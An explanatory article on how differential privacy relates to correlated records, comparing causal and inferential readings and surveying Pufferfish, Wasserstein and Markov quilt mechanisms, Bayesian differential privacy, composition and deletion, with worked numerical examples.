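The limit of e^ε, or 1.105, always applies to setting one record. It does not always apply to setting a person's status, because Ada's status affects the count through both her own record and her son's. It also does not always apply to observing one person's record, because that record gives evidence about the other's.

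### Why setting a record needs no assumption

Write d for Ada's record, y for everyone else's records, and *do* for setting a value, a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probability of a result t is then

Setting: Pr[t | do(d)] = Σ Pr[y] × Pr[M(d, y) = t]

Observing: Pr[t | d] = Σ Pr[y | d] × Pr[M(d, y) = t]

Each sum runs over all the values the other records might have. Replacing d with a different record leaves the weights Pr[y] in the first sum unchanged, because overwriting Ada's record doesn't change anyone else's. Differential privacy keeps each remaining factor within e^ε of its old value, so the whole sum stays within e^ε too. This holds however closely the records are correlated.

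In the second sum, as in the calculation of inferential privacy, the weights can change too, unless the records are independent or the observer already knows all the other records. The two supposed assumptions are therefore conditions under which the limit for setting a record also applies to observing one.

Tschantz and colleagues compare several such readings with the original definition. Here, a "population" means a set of probabilities, one for each combination of records that people might supply.

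| Reading, with a limit of e^ε | Relation to differential privacy |
|---|---|
| Observe all the records, one of which differs, in any population | Equivalent |
| Observe one record, in any population | Stronger, so differential privacy does not ensure it |
| Observe one record, in any population with independent records | Equivalent |
| Set all the records, one of which differs | Equivalent |
| Set one record, in one particular population | Weaker, but differential privacy ensures it |
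| Set one record, in any population | Equivalent |

Limiting the effect of setting one record in one particular population is a weaker requirement than differential privacy, because some combinations of records may never occur in that population. Suppose a database holds two records, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, but nobody in this population ever supplies a 2. A mechanism always outputs 0 if both records are 2, and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Setting one record to 2 has no effect, because the other is never 2, so the mechanism meets the requirement. But it isn't differentially private, because the probability of outputting 1 is 50% if the records are 2 and 1, and zero if both are 2. Requiring the limit in every population rules this mechanism out.

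The reading in which someone sets one record, in any population, is equivalent to differential privacy with the same ε. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's comparison of beliefs also needs no assumption about the data, but it matches differential privacy less closely. They show that a mechanism that meets their condition at ε/2 is differentially private at 3ε, for ε up to 0.45.

The causal reading requires that no record affects another. Tschantz and colleagues argue that this is a fact about the program and does not require people to be independent. The program's inputs are separate, and changing one leaves the others as they were, even if the people who supplied them are related.

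That answer works for a finished dataset, but a person's decision to join can affect which records it contains. If Ada's example persuades Byron to join, her decision adds two records, so the limit on its effect is e^(2ε). Bob's decision to join the social network likewise led to a friendship between two other people. McSherry's defence covers the effect of handing over a record, but Kifer and Machanavajjhala were asking about all the effects of taking part.

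Tschantz and colleagues suggest that causal models could make the second question precise. A curator could require that Bob's joining have only a limited effect on the release, including through friendships he led others to form. This effect would be hard to calculate because the curator would have to trace what Bob caused, and independence between records would not be the right test for that.

### If Ada or Byron stays out

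Suppose Ada declines to take part and Byron joins. Ada's record is blank, so the answer she would have given doesn't affect the count, but her health still affects it through Byron's record. If his status always matches hers, changing her status can alter the probability of a result by a factor of up to 1.105. If he inherits the disease from her only half the time and cannot get it any other way, the largest factor is about 1.05.

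Suppose Ada joins and Byron stays out. His status has no effect on the count, because a son's genes do not affect his mother's. But if their statuses always match, an observer can learn as much about him from Ada's record as they could have learned about her from his. In both cases, the observer's belief about the person who stayed out can rise from 50% to 52.5%.

Having no causal effect on a release therefore does not limit what it reveals about a non-member. This is true of Byron and also of the smoker born after the smoking study ended, who could not have affected it. The causal reading explains what differential privacy guarantees to someone deciding whether to join. How exposed someone is after staying out depends on how their data correlates with the members' data, and on how many of their relatives or friends are members.

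Tschantz and colleagues also consider how to add up the effects on a family. If both Ada and Byron take part, her status has an effect of up to 2ε and his has an effect of up to ε, for a total of 3ε. Setting both statuses at once has an effect of only 2ε, but they think 3ε is more reasonable because two people lose privacy. If Ada stayed out, the same method would give a total of 2ε, although the survey would hold only one record from the two of them.

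Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, say that differential privacy assumes that learning about one record from others does not violate privacy. This describes what its supporters take for granted better than any claim about independence does. The assumption is a value judgement about what should count as a violation, so someone can reject it and still accept every theorem about ε.

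Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) defend that judgement in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They were responding to Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions appeared to be as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older published data. Bun and colleagues replied that such a prediction is not about the individual, because it can change if she moves across the country or changes her name.

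That is a reasonable test for a learned pattern, but it does not settle Ada's case. Moving house would change a prediction based on her neighbours, but not what someone could learn about her genes from Byron's.

### Common phrasings that are wrong

Several short descriptions of differential privacy get its relation to independence wrong, in both directions.

| Wrong phrasing | Accurate version |
|---|---|
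| It assumes that people's records are independent. | It limits the effect of one record in any dataset. If records are independent, ε also limits how far beliefs about a person can change. |
| It assumes that the observer knows every other record. | It holds for any observer. For one who knows every other record, ε also limits how far beliefs can change. |
| Correlated records break the guarantee. | The guarantee still holds, but an observer may learn more about a person than the ε for one record suggests. |
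| It makes no assumptions, so correlation does not matter. | It makes no assumptions about the data, but correlation affects what a release reveals about members and non-members. |
| Nothing bad can happen because you took part. | Taking part can make any outcome up to e^ε times as likely. |

Some other privacy definitions depend on assumptions about the data. Noiseless privacy, for example, relies on the observer's uncertainty about the data instead of added noise. Desfontaines's thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, explains that correlations cause problems for definitions like this, which assume that the observer has only partial knowledge of the data.

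Recent papers still contain errors of this kind. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, write that a statistical release cannot compromise a person's privacy if their data are not in the database. They also refer to an "assumption of independent data entries", although they correctly say soon afterwards that the guarantee "holds regardless of correlations".

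*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) contains the opposite mistake, the claim that differential privacy "requires hiding all correlations". A differentially private study can still publish the correlation between smoking and cancer.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also call local differential privacy "inherently robust to correlations". In this version, each person adds noise to their own data before sending it to the curator. Correlations do not affect the guarantee for each person's report, but an observer can still combine the reports to learn more about one person. Suppose Ada and Byron always have the same disease status, and each reports it truthfully with probability 73.1% and falsely otherwise, which gives ε = 1. If both report that they have the disease, an observer's belief that Ada has it rises from 50% to 88.1%. If Ada sends nothing, Byron's report alone can raise it to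 73.1%.

The same thing can happen between one person's answers to different questions. In *The Hidden Cost of Correlation*, Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2025) used four real datasets to measure how much a noisy answer to one question reveals about the answer to another. The worst leaks were relatively rare, but the leak could be larger in one direction than the other, and standard measures of correlation did not predict its size accurately.

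Jayawardana and colleagues also proved that the leak can reach its maximum even when the correlation is weak, because an average correlation can hide a strong link among a few people. Suppose two rare diseases each affect one person in 10,000, and everyone with the first takes a certain drug while nobody with the second does. Across the whole population, each disease is only weakly correlated with taking the drug. But an observer who knows that a man has one of the two diseases could use his noisy answer about the drug to judge which one, even if he refused to answer any question about his illness.

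## Definitions and mechanisms that allow for dependence

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a release. A curator who wants to limit everything the release reveals about that person also has to consider how the person's data depend on other people's. Several privacy definitions allow for this dependence, and each requires the curator to state which facts to hide and how the data might have been generated. Some can also protect people who are not in the dataset, because the facts to hide can include facts about them.

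### Pufferfish

The most general of these is Pufferfish. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, present it as a framework for making definitions, in which an expert on the data specifies three things:

1. **Secrets.** These are statements that could harm someone if an observer learned whether they were true, such as "Bob has cancer".
2. **Pairs of secrets that an observer should not be able to tell apart.** The two statements in a pair cannot both be true, but both can be false.
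3. **A class of probability distributions.** Each distribution describes one way the data might have arisen, and so the beliefs of one possible observer.

The protection covers only the chosen pairs of statements. If the only pair is "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS", a release may reveal that he is ill, but not which of the two diseases he has.

Let X be a dataset drawn from a distribution θ in the class. A mechanism M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every output t, every θ and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂ that are both possible under θ,

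Pr[M(X) = t | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) = t | s₂, θ],

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. The probabilities cover the randomness in the data as well as the noise. By Bayes' rule, no release can then change an observer's odds between the two secrets by more than a factor of e^ε. Inferential privacy is a special case.

Ordinary differential privacy is another. For every person and every value, it has a pair of statements such as "Bob's record is in the data and has the value x" and "Bob has no record in the data". Its class contains every distribution in which people's records, and their decisions to take part, are independent of one another. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that with these choices the two definitions are equivalent at the same ε. One half of the proof is simple, because the class includes observers who are certain of every record but Bob's, and for them the formula above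 reduces to the one for neighbouring datasets. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) gives a similar equivalence for a different measure of leakage, and adds that a differentially private mechanism may offer no protection by that measure when records are correlated.

The independent class excludes anyone who could learn a general pattern from the data, such as the insurer who was unsure whether 5% or 15% of smokers develop lung disease. For that insurer, the smokers' records are correlated, because each case makes the higher rate more likely, which makes further cases more likely. If the curator adds such observers to the class, the release has to hide the disease rate too.

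If the class of distributions includes every possible one, Pufferfish becomes free-lunch privacy, which makes releases useless. Lange and colleagues show that at ε = 1, a free-lunch private mechanism can keep its error within a given margin 90% of the time only if that margin is more than half the full range of possible answers.

A curator can use Pufferfish to protect Bob when he is outside the data. The pair of secrets would be "Bob is ill" and "Bob is not ill", and each distribution would have to describe his health jointly with the members' records. The formula still applies because the mechanism's output can be correlated with Bob's health through those records, even if the mechanism never reads any data about him.

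### The Wasserstein mechanism

Pufferfish states a guarantee without saying how to achieve it. Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, gave the first mechanism that works for any secrets, pairs and distributions. To publish a single number, such as a count, the curator does the following:

1. For each pair of secrets and each distribution, work out how likely each true answer is if the first secret holds, and again if the second holds.
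2. Find the way of rearranging the first set of probabilities into the second that keeps the longest move as short as possible. The length of that move is called the ∞-Wasserstein distance.
3. Take the largest such distance over all pairs and distributions, and call it W.
4. Add Laplace noise of scale W/ε to the true answer.

The rearrangement matches each possible answer under one secret with answers at most W away under the other. Adding noise of scale W/ε makes any published figure at most e^ε times as likely to come from one answer as from its match. Summed over all the matched answers, the figure's total probability under one secret is therefore at most e^ε times its total probability under the other.

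In Song and colleagues' example, four people in close contact take part in a count of flu cases. The secret is whether one of them, Alice, has flu.

| Number of people with flu | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability overall | 10% | 15% | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| If Alice is well | 20% | 22.5% | 50% | 7.5% | 0% |
| If Alice is ill | 0% | 7.5% | 50% | 22.5% | 20% |

Rearranging the "well" row into the "ill" row requires moving all 20% out of the first column. The second column of the "ill" row holds only 7.5%, so at least 12.5% must move two places. Nothing has to move further, so W is 2 and the noise scale is 2/ε. Ordinary differential privacy would need a scale of 1/ε, and group privacy for all four people would need 4/ε.

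Now suppose Alice stays out and the count covers only the other three. If she is well, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 cases are 20%, 22.5%, 50% and 7.5%. If she is ill, they are 7.5%, 50%, 22.5% and 20%. One distribution can be turned into the other without moving any probability by more than one case, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough to protect her. Protecting the three members still requires noise of scale 2/ε, so protecting Alice as well does not make the count less accurate.

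Song and colleagues prove that W is never larger than the figure for group privacy. It can be just as large, as with the disease that infects all of Bob's family or none of it. W depends on the longest distance that any probability has to move, however small that probability is. If Alice had a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak that infected a whole town, and no outbreak could start without her, W would be about the size of the town. For large datasets with complicated dependence, calculating W becomes impractical.

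### The Markov quilt mechanism

Song and colleagues' second mechanism is faster, but it needs data in which the dependence follows a known network or sequence. Their main example is a record of one person's physical activity over a week. The curator wants to publish how much time the person spent on each activity while hiding what they were doing at any particular moment. Adding only enough noise to hide a single reading gives too little protection, because people usually continue an activity for many readings. Hiding all the readings together would take so much noise that the published times would be too inaccurate to use.

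A Markov quilt is a set of records that separates a target record from more distant ones. Once an observer knows the quilt, the records beyond it reveal nothing more about the target. For a statistic that one record can change by at most 1, the mechanism works like this:

1. Choose a target record and a quilt around it, and count the records inside the quilt, including the target. Call this number n.
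2. Find the largest factor by which changing the target can change the probability of any set of values in the quilt. Its natural logarithm is the influence, a.
3. If a is less than ε, this quilt requires noise of scale n/(ε − a). Otherwise it is unusable.
4. Try other quilts, including an empty one that counts every record as nearby, and keep the smallest scale.
5. Repeat for every target and every distribution in the class, and use the largest of the scales kept.

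The method divides ε into two parts. One part, a, accounts for what the quilt and the records beyond it reveal about the protected record. The remainder, ε − a, provides group privacy for the n nearby records.

Song and colleagues work through an example with a sequence of 100 yes/no records, ε = 1 and two possible distributions. The hardest record to protect is the eighth, under the distribution in which a no is followed by a yes 10% of the time and a yes is followed by a no 40% of the time. Its best quilt is records 3 and 13, with nine records between them and an influence of 0.31. The noise scale is therefore 9/(1 − 0.31), or about 13, compared with 100 for group privacy. If the curator deleted the eighth record before the release, only eight of the nine records inside the quilt would affect the result, and noise of scale 11.6 would protect the deleted record.

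They also tested the mechanism on real data, again at ε = 1. The table shows the error in the published shares of time, added up over all activities or levels of power use. Measured this way, the difference between two genuine sets of shares is at most 2.

| Data | Error with group privacy | Error with the quilt mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of individual cyclists | 2.32 | 0.41 |
| Activity of individual older women | 1.79 | 0.17 |
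| Activity of individual overweight women | 1.15 | 0.13 |
| One household's electricity use over two years | 102.9 | 0.019 |

Ghosh and Kleinberg's influence matrix gave no limit for any of these datasets, because the influences were too strong. But the quilt mechanism's results depend on a generous assumption. For each dataset, the class contained a single distribution, which the researchers estimated from the confidential data without counting the privacy loss. Lange and colleagues also object that the mechanism protects only against observers with limited background knowledge.

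### Dependent and Bayesian differential privacy

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal proposed dependent differential privacy in the same paper as their attack on friends' check-ins. Under their definition, two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record and in any others that change because of it. The curator sets the noise using a coefficient from 0 to 1 for each pair of records, which measures how strongly one depends on the other.

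Suppose Bob and nine relatives are in a count of people with a disease, and the curator sets each relative's coefficient at 0.5. The noise then has a scale of (1 + 9 × 0.5)/ε, or 5.5/ε. If the disease in fact always infects the whole family, the count changes by 10 and the true privacy loss is 1.8ε. If Bob is not in the data, the same rule gives a scale of 4.5/ε and a true loss of 2ε.

Song and colleagues point out that the method does not explain how to calculate its coefficients from a class of distributions. Pairwise coefficients also miss dependence that appears only when an observer combines several records. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that when the curator fixes the links in advance, the noise grows roughly in proportion to the length of a data stream.

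Bayesian differential privacy, which Yang, Sato and Nakagawa introduced in 2015, is a form of Pufferfish that also covers observers who already know some of the records. For every target record i, every set K of other records that an observer might know, and every set S of outputs, it requires

Pr[M(X) ∈ S | Xᵢ = x, X_K] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ S | Xᵢ = x′, X_K],

whatever the values x and x′. If K contains every other record, this is the formula for ordinary differential privacy. The smaller K is, the more the unknown records can add to the leak.

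If records are correlated only within groups of at most m, a curator can meet this definition by running an ordinary mechanism at ε/m. Underestimating m weakens the guarantee in proportion, so a curator who assumes groups of three when some have five may leak up to 5ε/3. As written, the definition covers only people with records. A curator could include a non-member as an extra record that the mechanism ignores. That person's limit would then fall to the one that group privacy gives for their relatives alone.

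A low correlation coefficient, the usual measure of how closely two quantities move together, does not justify using less noise. Lange and colleagues give a family of examples in which the coefficient between two records is close to zero but the privacy loss still approaches 2ε. In one example, one person in 10,000 has a certain gene. Nearly all of those people have a brother with a certain trait, compared with 1% of everyone else. The coefficient is about 0.1, but at ε = 1 the privacy loss for someone with the gene can reach 1.98.

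Knowing the form of the dependence can help. Lange and colleagues proved tighter limits for two common forms and tested them on real data. For bell-shaped quantities such as height, the noise must be larger than usual by a factor of

1 + m² ÷ (4(1/ρ − m + 2)),

where ρ is the highest correlation between any two records and ρ(m − 2) is less than 1. In a historical dataset of the heights of parents and children, they took m to be 3 and ρ to be 0.275, so the factor was 1.85 instead of 3. For the average height of the 897 people at ε = 1, that means noise of about half a centimetre instead of 0.85 centimetres. With groups of five and the same correlation, the formula would give 10.8, and the general factor of 5 would be better.

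For a sequence in which each record depends on the one before, the privacy loss is at most ε + 4 ln γ, where γ is the ratio of the highest transition probability to the lowest. This limit does not grow with the length of the sequence. But for 17,568 readings from one person's step counter, γ was about 7.5, so the method could not guarantee a loss below about 8. A loss of 8 could change an observer's odds by a factor of about 3,000.

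### Repeated releases

Under ordinary differential privacy, the total privacy loss from several releases is at most the sum of their individual losses. Pufferfish does not guarantee this. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanisms that leak nothing when run once but can reveal the whole dataset when run twice.

In one example, three people each give a yes/no answer, and an observer considers every combination equally likely. The mechanism tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the mechanism publishes whether the second and third answers each match the first. If it lands tails, it publishes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. After either output, the observer still thinks each person is equally likely to have answered yes or no, so ε is zero. The observer can work out all three answers after seeing both outputs, which takes three runs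 on average.

That mechanism is not differentially private, but a differentially private one can also leak information about a non-member faster than expected. Suppose Bob is outside a dataset that includes his brother. If Bob carries a certain gene, his brother has a 10% chance of a disease; if not, the chance is 0.01%. The curator publishes a randomised answer that is yes 10% of the time if the brother is ill and 1% of the time if he is well. One yes multiplies the odds that Bob carries the gene by 1.9. Two yeses, randomised independently, multiply them by 10.8, about three times the 3.6 that squaring 1.9 would give. This happens because one yes could easily be noise, while two are much stronger evidence that the brother is ill. Group privacy still limits the change in odds to a factor of 10 for one release and 100 for both.

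Zhao (2019), in *Composition Properties of Bayesian Differential Privacy*, states that losses add up under that definition, and Lange and colleagues repeat the claim. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the releases as if they were independent once the target's record is fixed, but they all depend on the same unknown records. In a version of Bob's case that shows the error, Bob is in the data and has an even chance of carrying the gene. The answer is yes 10% of the time if he carries it and his brother is ill, 1% if only one of these is true, and 0.1% if neither is. A single release can change an observer's odds about either brother by a factor of at most 19. If the losses added up, two releases could change the odds by a factor of at most about 360, but two yes answers multiply the odds that Bob carries the gene by about 1,080.

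Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish losses add up, and continue to do so after post-processing, only if the mechanisms satisfy constraints like those of differential privacy. They therefore recommend starting with a differentially private mechanism and converting its ε into a Pufferfish loss. To convert it for Bob, the curator picks the b members whom his illness affects most. If his illness can change the probability of everybody else's records by a factor of at most e^a, his loss is at most a + bε. The table uses invented figures for Bob as a non-member, with ε = 0.02 for each release.

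| Members in the group | b | a | Limit after one release | Limit after ten releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His household | 3 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| His household and close friends | 13 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| Everyone in the data | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 200 |

Every row gives a valid limit, so the curator can use the lowest. The second row is lowest for one release and the first for ten, because a counts only once however many releases there are. The quilt mechanism splits the loss in the same way, and Song and colleagues show that its losses add up if every release uses the same ε and the same choice of quilts.

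### Comparisons with scrubbed data

Coupled-worlds privacy also compares a release with one made without a person's record. It requires that, for every data distribution in a chosen class, someone who has only the data without that record could produce a release that looks almost the same as the real one. Because the definition treats the data as random, uncertainty about other people's records can provide some of the protection that would otherwise have to come from noise.

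According to Song and colleagues, this definition requires adding noise of about 1/ε to the flu count, which hides whether Alice took part but may not hide whether she had flu. Removing her record leaves the records of the colleagues she infected. If she was never in the data, there is nothing to remove, so any release would pass the test for her.

Gehrke, Lui and Pass proposed zero-knowledge privacy in their paper on social networks. It requires that someone be able to imitate the release using only limited aggregate information about the data left after one person's record is removed, such as the answers of a random sample of members. This restricts what a release can reveal about a non-member, because nobody can imitate detailed results from a small sample.

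Suppose a network has 100,000 people in groups of 200 friends, and the permitted sample is 100 people. The sample has an 82% chance of including none of Bob's friends, in which case it reveals nothing about his group's politics. A release that satisfies the definition can therefore reveal little about that group, whether or not Bob is a member. But it cannot be much more accurate than a survey of 100 people, which typically has an error of five percentage points. Each further release allows another sample as well as another ε, and after 50 releases the samples would include about ten people from Bob's group. Kifer and Machanavajjhala write that matching the aggregate information to the type of correlation is an open problem.

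### Deletion requests

A person who has left a dataset is in the same position as one who never joined. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted, but the records that remain may still reveal what the deleted one contained. Massny and colleagues argue that a right to be forgotten should also limit this inference. In their mechanism, the curator either publishes each remaining record exactly or leaves it blank, without adding noise.

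In one example, which uses a sequence of yes/no records, a yes immediately after the deleted record is 20 times as likely if the deleted record was a yes than if it was a no. A no in that position changes the odds by a factor of only 1.24. If the curator publishes only this next record and wants no output to change the odds by more than a factor of 2, it must always blank a yes. It must also blank some noes, because otherwise a blank would always mean yes. Blanking 15% of the noes is just enough to reduce the factor for a blank to 2, so the curator can still publish the record about 84% of the time.

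A rule that ignored the record's value would have to blank it every time, because publishing a yes even occasionally would break the limit. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) had already shown that such rules publish less than they could. But the more flexible rule distorts the data, because every yes next to a deletion disappears.

In a longer sequence, publishing more of one record reduces how much of the next can be published. Massny and colleagues show how to find the best balance, provided that each record is a yes or a no, that the curator decides on each one separately, and that everyone knows the probabilities linking them.

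### The need to know the dependence

The main objection to all these methods is that a curator rarely knows how people's data depend on one another. A hospital may not know which of its patients are related, let alone who their relatives outside the data are. A person's decision about whether to take part can also reveal something about them. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) concerns data in which people's wish for privacy is related to what they have to hide. For example, if one person in ten has a disease, and 30% of people with it decline to join a study, compared with 5% of people without it, then someone who declines has a 40% chance of having the disease, and adding noise to the study's results cannot hide that.

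Kifer and Machanavajjhala reply that assumptions are unavoidable, because a guarantee that makes none leaves almost nothing worth publishing, and that it is better to state them openly. They are right about guarantees that limit what observers can learn, but a curator can still choose differential privacy, a more modest guarantee that needs no such assumptions.

Song and colleagues show that small mistakes in the assumptions do limited harm. If an observer's beliefs lie outside the chosen class, the privacy loss rises from ε to at most ε + 2Δ. Here e^Δ is the largest factor by which the observer's probability for any dataset, given a secret, differs from that of the closest distribution in the class. Because Δ compares probabilities of whole datasets, small errors can add up. A 1% error in the probability of each of 100 records could make Δ about 1, which would add about 2 to the bound.

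Bai and colleagues point out that the curator needs only an upper limit on people's influence on one another. Setting that limit too high reduces accuracy but not privacy. Unlike the Wasserstein mechanism, methods that begin with a differentially private mechanism still limit each record's effect if the assumed dependence is wrong. Suppose a curator using the Wasserstein mechanism is certain that exactly one of two candidates received a job offer. Under that assumption, the number of offers is always 1, so W is zero and the mechanism publishes the exact number. If both candidates in fact received offers, it publishes 2, revealing that both did.

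The objection is weakest where the same rules of dependence apply to everybody. For example, a curator could use the laws of inheritance to calculate the noise needed to protect any full sibling of someone in the dataset, without knowing who the siblings are. Infections and friendships don't follow fixed rules, so the curator would have to estimate the dependence, possibly from data that don't include the person outside the dataset.
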